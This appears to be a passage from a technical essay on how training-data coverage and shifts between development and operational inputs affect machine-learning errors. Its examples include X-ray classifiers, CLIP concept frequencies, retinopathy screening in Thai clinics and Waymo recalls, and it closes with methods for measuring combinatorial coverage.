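Researchers need to know a system's training data to link coverage to error directly. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), researchers measured how well face datasets cover combinations of age, race and gender, trained their own classifiers, and measured the classifiers' disparities. They attribute much of the disparity to the data. Outsiders can't repeat this for many commercial systems, since Silva and Valença (2026), in *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, still found Amazon and Face++ insufficiently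 open about their training data.

### Hidden groups in X-ray images

In the face audits, researchers chose the groups in advance, but medical images often contain groups that nobody has labelled. A class such as "lung cancer" includes several kinds of tumour that look different, and a system can score well on the whole class while doing badly on one kind. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification.

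Their most striking example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray. The researchers examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes, noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set by whether they showed one.

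Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The network's positive findings were correct 90% of the time in images with a drain and 60% of the time in images without.

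Drains were present in 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, and according to the researchers, cases with drains were also more common in the dataset as a whole. A network that only detected drains could therefore find most of the cases. The patients without drains have not yet been treated, and a missed diagnosis is most dangerous for them. Both their rarity and the misleading cue make their cases easier to miss. Training on more untreated cases would make the cue less predictive, but might not remove it.

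In the same study, a hip fracture network with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of fractures overall. It detected 91.1% of cervical fractures, which break the neck of the thigh bone and made up 13% of cases, and 90.0% of subtle fractures, which made up 6%. Both rates were significantly lower than the overall rate. The network did better on subtrochanteric fractures, which occur further down the bone, detecting 95.7% even though they made up only 5% of cases. That rate is uncertain because the data included only 29 such fractures, but detection rates across the three groups did not consistently rise with frequency.

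Hospital records may not contain the property that distinguishes the cases where a model fails. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that failures in medical imaging often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic groups that don't match the information available to developers. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) raises the same problem for differences in the image signal, which aren't recorded in clinical logs.

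Clustering images by a network's internal representation can help find groups with high error rates, but not always. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried it on the pneumothorax cases, 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. The network had learned to use the drain as a cue. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes* points out that training encourages networks to discard variation irrelevant to the task. Differences between scanners may then disappear from the representation even if they still affect accuracy.

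### Counting concepts in web-scale data

Studies of vision-language models can compare thousands of concepts instead of a few groups. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five datasets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images each. For the main analysis, they counted an image only if its caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including ten versions of CLIP, which matches images with text and can classify a picture without further training by choosing the class name that fits it best.

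Across models and tasks, performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of training images)

Each tenfold increase in images adds about the same number of percentage points, b, to accuracy. If b were 5, going from 10 images of a bird to 100 would raise accuracy by 5 points and require 90 new images. The next 5 points would require 900, and the 5 points after that 9,000. If the relationship is causal, a fixed number of new images raises accuracy far more in a sparse cell than in a crowded one. The pattern can't continue indefinitely, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

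More than two-thirds of the concepts occurred at almost negligible frequencies. The web collections also had similar gaps, with correlations between their concept counts ranging from 0.63 to 0.97, so a developer who replaces one collection with another is likely to find many of the same concepts missing.

The straight lines hide some variation because Udandarao and colleagues averaged the results of concepts with similar counts. Frequency predicts the average well, but models may still do much better or worse on a particular rare concept. Models may also do worse on rare concepts because those concepts are harder to recognise. The researchers collected 130,000 images of the 290 rarest concepts, and CLIP models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on these than on ImageNet. But the rare concepts include the tropical kingbird and the wormsnake, which are easy to confuse with related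 species.

Udandarao and colleagues also removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images from a collection of 200 million, retrained the model, and found the same trend at a lower level of accuracy. They found it again in models trained on 30 million artificial image-caption pairs with a different distribution of concepts. The artificial data are better evidence on whether difficulty explains the trend, because if accuracy changes with a concept's frequency, the concept's difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the ranking of concepts by frequency changed.

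Later work has narrowed the performance gap between rare and common concepts but has not closed it. In the 2024 comparison, larger CLIP models were already narrowing the gap, gaining about 1.58 points on the rare concepts for each extra point on ImageNet. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that CLIP performs relatively well when trained on very unbalanced data, and examined the role of learning from captions, the training task and the amount of data. The paper then applied its findings to improve ordinary classifiers trained on unbalanced data.

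Outsiders can't count the training examples for many recent commercial models. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) therefore uses the frequency of emotion words in Google Books as a proxy and correlates it with the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on each emotion. The proxy is loose, since a word can be common in books while clear pictures of the emotion are rare. An emotion with a rare name may also be hard to tell apart from others on a face.

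### Rare groups and hard groups

The hidden stratification study gives the most direct evidence that a model can perform worse on a common subgroup than on a rarer one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on 13,942 cases from MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only as normal or abnormal. Metal hardware, such as screws and plates, appeared in 11% of the abnormal cases, and the network's AUC for these cases was 0.98. Degenerative joint disease appeared in 43% of the abnormal cases, but its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.91 overall.

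Hardware is easy to see on an X-ray, while the signs of degenerative disease are subtle. The labels were also poor. A radiologist's review found that the original labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal. A developer who looked only at counts would have expected failures in the wrong cell. Collecting more degenerative cases with the same labelling process would have added more wrong labels.

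A simple learning curve helps to separate the effects:

error = h + k / √n

Here n is the number of training examples in a cell, k describes how much the network gains from examples, and h is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. Real curves need not follow a square root exactly. Suppose a crowded cell has 10,000 examples, with h = 0.20 and k = 1, and a sparse cell has 100 examples, with h = 0.01 and k = 2. Both have an error of 21%. Quadrupling the number of examples would reduce the error to only 20.5% in the crowded cell, but to 11% in the sparse cell. The map would show the same misbehaviour probability for both original cells, although only the sparse cell's error is mainly due to a lack of data.

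To measure the effect of sparsity, researchers can change the amount of training data for a group, retrain the network and test it on the same inputs as before, so that the difficulty of the inputs stays fixed. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) comes close to this design. Its method, DynamiCS, shows a model images of rare concepts more often during training. The researchers compared DynamiCS with RECLIP, an existing way of training CLIP-like models, on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, arranged by how often each class appeared in the captions.

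Cutting RECLIP's training data in half at random lowered accuracy for concepts of every frequency. DynamiCS also used half as many samples as the full RECLIP run, but it was more accurate than that run on rare concepts and almost as accurate on common ones. Since the test classes were the same, differences in class difficulty can't explain the gain. This is good evidence that seeing rare concepts more often during training improves accuracy on them. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of collecting new examples for a single group, because DynamiCS resamples existing images and changes the mix for all concepts.

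Language models show a similar effect. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that small models understood rare words better when trained on 100 million words instead of 10 million, with model size unchanged. But the larger text also contained more common words, which may have helped the models work out the rare ones from context. The benchmark draws its rare words from the training text, so models trained on the two amounts of text may have been tested on different words.

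These experiments support the view that sparse data cause more failures on average, but they don't show how much of the gap in *Gender Shades* or in the police tests is due to sparse data. Abundant data don't guarantee high accuracy either, since some frequent classes had lower accuracy even in the DynamiCS experiments.

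## How do the inputs met in operation differ from the development data?

If a network fails on inputs from one cell of a feature map, the harm after release depends on how much of the operational data falls in that cell, which developers rarely know in advance. A development-to-operation shift is a difference between development and operational data that changes the system's accuracy. Zohdinasab and colleagues use the term for a fall in accuracy, but accuracy can also rise, for example if most of the new inputs are easy.

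### Three kinds of change

Inputs in cells that the developers already know may become more frequent, as thin, broken strokes do when people fill in forms with hard pencils. Inputs may also fall in cells that were empty in the development data, or beyond the edge of the grid. If a digit reader developed on pen strokes receives digits drawn with a fingertip on a screen, some strokes may be bolder than any seen in development.

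The right answer for the same input may also change. A vertical line with a long upstroke is usually a 1 if a German wrote it, but could be a 7 if an American did. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested a Google system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, on photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The paper notes that a programme with few eye doctors may refer only severe cases, while a better-funded one may also refer milder ones. The right answer for the same photograph of moderate disease would then be "refer" only in the better-funded programme.

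P(X) is the distribution of inputs, and P(Y | X) is the distribution of right answers for a given input. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls a change in P(X) feature drift and a change in P(Y | X) concept drift. Only feature drift is a coverage problem. Under concept drift, a cell of the feature map may already hold thousands of examples, and adding more with the old labels would worsen the problem. The developers need to relabel the existing examples.

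### Weighting each cell by its frequency

If developers know how accurate the system is in each cell and how often each cell occurs in operation, they can calculate its overall accuracy in use:

operational accuracy = Σ q_c × a_c

Here q_c is the share of operational inputs that fall in cell c, and a_c is the system's accuracy in that cell. Test accuracy is the same sum with the test set's shares in place of q_c. In software testing, an operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) explains that testing with such a profile should find the failures most likely to occur in operation.

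Suppose a cell holds 0.5% of the development data and 10% of the operational data, and the system is 20% accurate inside the cell and 99% accurate elsewhere. Then

development: 0.005 × 0.20 + 0.995 × 0.99 = 0.986

operation: 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.911

Accuracy falls from about 98.6% to 91.1%, although the model is unchanged. The fall equals the increase in the cell's share (9.5 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the cell and the rest of the data (79 points). A developer might overlook the cell's errors in a test set of 10,000 images, where they would make up 40 of about 140 errors. In 10,000 operational images, they would make up 800 of 890.

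The calculation is less certain if the test set is small. In a test set of 1,000 images, the cell would hold five. One correct answer in five is compatible with a true accuracy of 4% to 62% (Wilson interval, 95% confidence), so accuracy in operation could be from 89.5% to 95.3%. If the cell were empty, test accuracy would be 99%, and the range for accuracy in operation would widen to 89.1% to 99.1%.

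A change in how often inputs fall in each cell of the feature map affects overall accuracy only if accuracy differs between cells. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but the inputs within each class look the same as before. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) reports preliminary results in which label shift made accuracy in operation very different from accuracy before release.

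The Thai screening data illustrate both possibilities. In one health region, 32% of the photographs showed at least moderate retinopathy, compared with 6% in another. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that the human graders, taken together, detected 73.4% of such images and correctly cleared 98.0% of the rest. If those rates held in both regions, the graders would be 96.5% accurate in the region with less disease and 90.2% in the other. Google's system detected 96.8% and correctly cleared 95.6%. Because these two rates are nearly equal, its accuracy would be about 96% in both regions.

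The formula works as a forecast only if the accuracy within each cell stays fixed. Concept drift breaks this condition, and so does a change in a property that has no axis on the map. In the earlier example of the thin-stroke cell, the network correctly classified every upright digit but only a fifth of the slanted ones. If slanted digits rise from a tenth of the cell to half in operation, accuracy there drops from 92% to 60%. The developer would not see this shift on the map if the cell's share of the inputs stayed the same.

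Finer cells reduce this problem but leave fewer test inputs in each. *Operation is the hardest teacher* also points out that it is tricky to find classes of inputs on which a neural network behaves uniformly. For this reason, the formula can't replace a test on data from the place where the system will work, which *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) considers necessary before anyone adopts a model. (How to do this with few labels is a question of cost, which comes later.)

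### Where the differences come from

Developers often use the data that are easiest to get, a practice known as convenience sampling. Retinal photographs come largely from places with well-equipped eye clinics and digital archives. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, the public datasets are concentrated in a few regions, and nearly half the world's population has no representative images in them. Fewer than 20% of the datasets include patient demographics, so developers who use the others can't include age or ethnicity in a feature map.

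Cleaning the data can then remove unusual cases. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues started with 29,943 photographs and excluded 4,595 (15%) that the local grader, the system or both classified as ungradable. They also excluded patients with certain other retinal diseases, such as age-related macular degeneration. Both choices are understandable, since a diagnosis can't be scored against a photograph that doesn't show the retina clearly. But clinics will still receive these patients, and the researchers acknowledge the exclusions may have inflated the system's measured performance.

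Equipment and working habits differ at new sites. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* discusses screening in medical camps and public spaces, where workers with little training use handheld cameras and usually don't dilate the patient's pupils. Reports suggest that taking photographs this way cuts the proportion of gradable images by about 20%.

Different equipment doesn't always reduce accuracy. The cameras in the Thai programme ranged from 2 to 18 megapixels, according to *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras*, yet Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues found that Google's system performed well across cameras from several manufacturers. One reason may be that the network uses images of 779 by 779 pixels, about 0.6 megapixels, so even the lowest-resolution camera supplied more pixels than the network needed. A map with camera resolution as an axis might have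 shown large gaps that had little effect on accuracy.

Data from one part of the year may also lack what happens in another. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo's driverless taxis had difficulty with traffic disruptions during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. A developer who recorded the city's traffic only from September to May would have no data from that evening. Similarly, data recorded only in July would include few of the school buses that are common in September.

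Finally, people change what they do once a system is in use. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reported that nurses in Thailand sometimes retook or edited photographs that Google's system had rejected. A better photograph is closer to the development data, but an edited one may fall in a cell for bright, clear images while still lacking the details needed for a diagnosis. The development data may also contain no edited photographs.

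### Poor photographs in Thai clinics

Google's screening system is unusually well documented, because researchers studied it both on archived photographs and in clinics. Low image quality was the feature value that caused difficulty. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics. They found that clinics with limited resources had difficulty producing photographs that met the system's thresholds for image quality.

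According to MIT Technology Review, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Retinal Physician reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in a later Thai study.

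Ungradable photographs were already fairly common before release. The grader or the system considered 15% of the archive ungradable, and Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues had allowed for 20% when calculating how many patients they needed. The larger difference is that they left these images out of the performance figures. Suppose 100 people with retinopathy come to a clinic, and the system rejects the photographs of 20 of them. If it detects 97% of the disease in the other photographs, it finds about 78 cases at that visit. The 20 people whose photographs were rejected depend on a second appointment, which some of them will miss.

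The evidence doesn't establish that missing training data caused the rejections. MIT Technology Review says the developers had trained the model on high-quality scans, which is consistent with a coverage gap. But they had also designed it to reject poor images, because a patient wrongly told they have no disease can lose their sight. With a lower threshold, the system would have rejected fewer photographs and probably misread more. Training on more dark photographs might have helped it read some of them, but not those in which the signs of disease are invisible.

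The rejections were not necessarily mistakes, although nurses believed that some of the rejected scans showed healthy eyes. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues asked specialists to review a sample of archived images where the system and the local grader disagreed about whether the image could be graded. The specialists agreed with the system in 70.9% of cases and with the grader in 29.0%.

The system's diagnoses in the clinics were generally accurate. Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. The system detected 91.4% of vision-threatening cases and correctly cleared 95.4% of the others. The retina specialists who checked its work detected 84.8% and cleared 95.5%. The closest figures from the archived photographs, for severe retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina,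 were 93.6% and 98.2%. The system was therefore slightly less accurate in the clinics than on the archive, though the patients and the checking procedures also differed.

The archive figures may be too high. When the system and the local grader agreed on a photograph, the researchers usually accepted their answer without asking a specialist. Specialists checked a random 5% of these agreements, and extrapolating from that sample lowered the system's estimated detection rate for moderate or worse disease from 96.8% to 86.2%. A developer who sees accuracy drop after release should therefore check whether the earlier figure was right before concluding that the inputs have changed.

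The clinical study did not test a known weakness of the system. On the archived images, the system missed 18 of 398 cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. Many of the missed cases showed inactive scar tissue or marks from earlier laser treatment, and the 2019 paper suggests additional training on difficult cases. The clinical study excluded patients who had already had laser treatment. This makes sense for a screening study, since these patients have usually seen a specialist, but it means the results can't show whether the system had improved on laser-treated eyes. Google reports that the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings.

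### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's driving system also met difficult inputs after release, though regulators' files disclose much less about its development data. In 2026 the company recalled 3,871 driving systems because its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. Its account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

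The feature value was a freeway lane or ramp closed for construction. Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones in one event on April 11 and five more on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. A passenger in one May incident told CBS News that the car sped up despite construction signs and lights.

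The filing does not state how common closed lanes were in Waymo's development data. Waymo began running its taxis on California freeways only in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. City streets have roadworks too, but not freeway ramps or cones at freeway speed, so the taxis met these inputs more often once the service opened to freeways.

The misbehaviour probability is also unknown. The filing reports thirteen entries into closures on the three dates, but not how many closures the cars handled correctly. The failure rate would be 50% if the cars encountered 26 closures, but 0.1% if they encountered 13,000. Because all the cars run similar software, several cars entering the same closure are closer to one repeated failure than to several independent ones.

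Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Either or both explanations could apply to the Bay Area events. A failure to recognise cones or signs could result from too few training examples, poor sensor data or a badly chosen threshold. If the software recognised the closure but gave more weight to avoiding another hazard, the fault lies in how it ranks dangers, and more pictures of cones might not help. According to the filing, the cars in Phoenix failed to recognise the closures, but the field for the underlying cause is blank.

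The remedy covered both possibilities. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow down when a car detects that it may be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance and allow more help from remote staff. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25.

On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone, on U.S. Route 101. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break, in which police slow the traffic behind them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market that had them and said that the construction-zone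 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions.

These incidents show that the remedy was incomplete, but they do not show which part was inadequate. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A traffic break can happen on a freeway outside a construction zone, so that improvement may not have applied to the incident with the patrol vehicles.

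### School buses and floodwater

A system can fail in a situation that its developers have not obviously neglected. Waymo recalled 3,067 driving systems in December 2025 because its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted the movements of other road users. Waymo had programmed the cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses, and after the release the software could wrongly treat a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking it. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

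This account points to design rather than missing data, because the behaviour appeared only after the new release. A coverage gap is still possible, since the development data for the new prediction method may have contained too few stopped school buses, or the tests before release may have included too few to expose the change. The filing doesn't describe the development data or the tests.

Later events made the explanation less certain. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Either the update didn't fully correct the error, or there was another cause. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no such citations since March 2026.

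NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit in April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. If the software had no adequate rule for what to do after detecting a flooded road, more training images of flooded roads would not have helped much.

As an interim remedy, Waymo tried to keep its cars off such roads with weather-related controls and changes to the cars' road maps. In the accuracy formula, this lowers q_c, the share of operational inputs in the cell, and leaves a_c, the accuracy there, unchanged. The share did not fall to zero. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that two Waymo cars later stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and that the company paused its service across Texas,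 Georgia and Tennessee.

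## How can gaps be found, and how much coverage is enough?

A developer can find an empty cell in a two-axis feature map by looking at it. Ten features produce far too many cells to check this way, so a program has to search for the gaps that matter, first in the development data and, after release, in incoming inputs.

### Gaps between well-covered features

Suppose the test set for a car's camera system contains 2,000 scenes. Each has a label for the weather (dry, rain or snow), the light (day or night) and the road user in view (a car or a cyclist), which makes 12 full combinations. The counts are invented:

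| Weather | Day, car | Day, cyclist | Night, car | Night, cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 700 | 200 | 300 | 60 |
| Rain | 260 | 60 | 120 | 12 |
| Snow | 198 | 2 | 88 | 0 |

Only two scenes show a cyclist in snow. A developer who checked one feature at a time would miss this gap, because snow appears in 288 scenes and a cyclist in 334.

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes how to find such gaps automatically. In the paper, a pattern is any combination of values for some or all of the features, and it is uncovered if fewer than a chosen number of inputs match it. With a threshold of 30, the table contains four uncovered patterns: a cyclist in snow (2 scenes), a cyclist in snow by day (2), a cyclist in snow at night (0), and a cyclist in rain at night (12).

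Two of these entries are redundant. If the data contain too few cyclists in snow altogether, they must also contain too few by day and too few at night. Asudeh and colleagues therefore list only the maximal uncovered patterns, which are those that satisfy

cov(P) < τ, and cov(P′) ≥ τ for every parent P′ of P

Here cov(P) is the number of inputs that match pattern P, τ is the threshold, and a parent is the pattern you get by leaving one of P's features open. The parents of "cyclist in snow" are "snow", with 288 scenes, and "cyclist", with 334, so the pattern is maximal. "Cyclist in rain at night" is also maximal, because its three parents have 132, 72 and 72 scenes. Keeping only these two maximal patterns shortens the developer's list from four entries to two.

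A program that starts with the most general patterns can also skip every more specific version of an uncovered pattern. This matters because ten features with five values each give about 60 million patterns. In the worst case, the list of maximal patterns itself grows exponentially with the number of features. But on a million Airbnb listings with 35 attributes, the researchers' program needed only about ten seconds to find the uncovered patterns that fix one or two attributes.

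They also examined the records of 6,889 criminal defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica had published during an investigation of racial bias in risk scores. Every individual value of sex, age, race and marital status occurred at least ten times, but at a threshold of ten the data still had 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which fixed only two attributes. For example, only two people in the data were widowed and Hispanic, and both had reoffended. A model that followed these two examples closely would predict that every widowed Hispanic person will reoffend.

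### One example or thirty?

Asudeh and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 30, a rule of thumb from statistics, and support it with an experiment on the same records. They trained a simple classifier to predict reoffending, with 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 Hispanic women in the training data, and tested it on 20 others. With none in the training data, the classifier was less than 50% accurate on this group. Accuracy on the group rose as more were added, but the gains slowed at around 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76% throughout, so measuring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

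Twenty people are too few to settle on a threshold. Ten correct predictions out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 30% to 70% (Wilson interval, 95% confidence). Thirty test examples also give limited assurance, because a system that passes all 30 in a cell might still fail on 11% of the inputs there.

Combinatorial testing, a method from conventional software, needs only one example of each combination. It rests on the finding, summarised in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021), that one or two parameters cause most software failures. Testers therefore often test every pair of values instead of every full combination. The camera example has six pairs of weather and light, six of weather and road user, and four of light and road user, 16 in all. Each scene contains three pairs, and six well-chosen scenes can cover all 16.

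Coverage is then the number of pairs of values in the data divided by the number of valid pairs. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with four parameters that each take the value 0 or 1, which makes 24 pairs of values. Their small test set includes 19 of them, or 79%, but only half of the possible pairs of values for one pair of parameters. Because the overall percentage doesn't show this, they also report the coverage of the least-covered pair of parameters.

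If one example is enough to count a pair as covered, the camera test set covers all 16 pairs, including cyclists in snow, which appear in two scenes. With a threshold of 30 examples, it covers 15 of 16 pairs (94%) and 9 of 12 full combinations (75%).

The higher threshold suits neural networks better. A conventional programming error usually appears whenever its triggering combination occurs, so one test can expose it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a machine-learning model learns from repetition, and one occurrence in the training data may not influence it. They therefore measure how often each combination occurs. One test is also weak evidence about a network, because the network may detect one cyclist in snow and miss the next.

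### Comparing two datasets

Developers often want to know whether one dataset contains combinations that another lacks. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure for this, set difference combinatorial coverage:

difference(T, S) = (number of combinations in T but not in S) / (number of combinations in T)

If T is the data from a new city, with all 16 pairs, and S is a development set that lacks only cyclists in snow, the difference is 1/16, or about 6%. Swapping T and S gives the share of pairs in the development data that the new city lacks, which is zero here.

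In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) tried the measure on MNIST. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. Each image had four features: which digit it shows, whether that digit normally contains a closed loop, how bright the image is on average, and where it falls on a 25-cell map. The map's axes came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them.

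Four features make six pairs per image. The researchers counted an image as uncovered if at least one of its pairs never occurred among the upright digits. At each rotation they tested 10,000 images:

| Rotation | Uncovered images | Accuracy on uncovered images | Accuracy on covered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 161 | 81% | 96% |
| 30° | 375 | 51% | 76% |
| 45° | 1,683 | 18% | 49% |
| 60° | 2,126 | 10% | 31% |
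| 90° | 3,152 | 9% | 21% |

The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, so a developer could use the method to find difficult test cases. But most of the errors were on covered images. At 45 degrees, the network misread about 1,380 uncovered images and 4,240 covered ones. None of the four features directly measured rotation, the property that had changed.

The set difference also doesn't measure how many inputs contain a missing combination. Cody and colleagues compared two training sets against the same 30,000 rotated digits and got nearly equal differences, 0.078 and 0.070. But 1,337 of the digits contained a combination missing from the first training set, compared with 232 for the second.

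The method is also harder to apply after release because two of the four features, the digit and its loop, come from the label, which operational data usually lack. A developer could use the network's prediction instead, but predictions are least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

### Coverage of learned features

Using weather and road user as axes requires someone to record them for every scene. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) instead takes its axes from a variational autoencoder. Like an ordinary autoencoder, it compresses and reconstructs images, but training also pushes each of the compressed numbers towards a standard bell curve. On dSprites, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel images of simple shapes, the autoencoder reduced each image's 4,096 pixels to six numbers. Five corresponded to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape. The sixth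 barely varied with the image, and the method ignores such numbers.

To measure a test set's coverage, the program first discards images too unlike the training data. It converts each remaining image into a list of numbers, divides the range of each number into intervals, and records which combinations of two or more intervals occur. Coverage is the fraction of feasible combinations that occur.

The bell curves let developers estimate which combinations are feasible. In a space with many such dimensions, nearly all inputs lie within a shell around the centre, so Dola and colleagues treat combinations outside the shell as infeasible. The developer chooses what share of inputs the shell should contain, and the researchers suggest 0.95 for non-critical systems and 0.99999 for critical ones.

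This choice can determine whether a gap is counted. For example, only about one input in 800 lies as far from the centre as a combination in which all five numbers are more than two standard deviations from their averages. At 0.95, the program treats that combination as infeasible and removes it from the denominator. At 0.99999, it counts the combination as missing until a test includes it.

A more serious limit is that the autoencoder and the filter are trained on the same data as the network under test. If those data contain no snow, the filter will probably discard snowy scenes, and coverage can reach 100% without them. *TEASMA* (2023) notes that the method measures coverage only for inputs that follow the training distribution. The method can show that a test set covers part of that distribution poorly or lacks an unusual combination of familiar features, but it is poorly suited to finding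 values absent from the training data.

Dola and colleagues found that coverage correlated positively with the number of fault-revealing inputs in a test set. A larger test set tends to increase both, so such a correlation is most informative when the test sets compared are the same size.

### Watching the inputs after release

Once a system is in use, software can place each logged input on the development map, using the same formulas and intervals. The developer then compares each cell's share of the logged inputs with its share of the development data. Features such as stroke thickness can be measured without labels, so the comparison can start on the first day. The software should count inputs beyond the edge of the grid separately instead of adding them to the last interval.

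The map can reveal only changes along its axes, but an out-of-distribution detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs, doesn't need named features. Dola and colleagues use a detector called Likelihood Regret for their filter. It starts with a trained autoencoder's estimate of how probable an input is, then trains the encoder further on that input alone and measures how much the estimate rises. The estimate rises much more for an unfamiliar input, because the encoder already suits familiar ones, so the detector flags any input whose rise exceeds a threshold.

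A low threshold causes false alarms, and a high one causes missed detections. Dola and colleagues describe setting the threshold to best separate the simple shapes in dSprites from handwritten characters, pictures of clothes, blank images and random noise. These inputs differ greatly from the shapes, so a threshold that works for them may fail to flag an image of a cyclist in snow when the training data contain many cyclists and plenty of snow but few images of both together.

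The digit experiment by Cody and colleagues allows a rough check of how well coverage would work as an alarm. If the software flagged every uncovered image, then at 15 degrees of rotation the flags would catch only about 7% of the network's errors, and 81% of the flagged images would be false alarms, meaning the network had read them correctly. At 90 degrees, the flags would catch 35% of the errors, and 9% of the flagged images would be false alarms.

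The researchers also tried a looser rule that counts an image as uncovered if its region of the autoencoder map contains any uncovered image. At 90 degrees, this rule would flag 86% of the images and catch 85% of the errors, no better than flagging images at random.

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and nearly 50,000 familiar ones, so about one alarm in 530 would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 1,000 false alarms, but the detector would usually miss more unfamiliar inputs at the higher threshold. Someone then has to inspect and label the flagged inputs.

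### How long a rare value takes to appear

If a feature value occurs in a share p of inputs, and the inputs are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once in n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a value occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once reaches 95% at n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or about 30,000 inputs. A digit reader that processes 1,000 forms a day would take a month to reach that number. If the detector misses a fifth of the inputs with this value, a 95% chance of flagging at least one requires about 37,500 inputs. Asudeh and colleagues suggest a threshold of 30 examples, and a 95% chance of collecting that many would require about 395,000 inputs even with a perfect detector.

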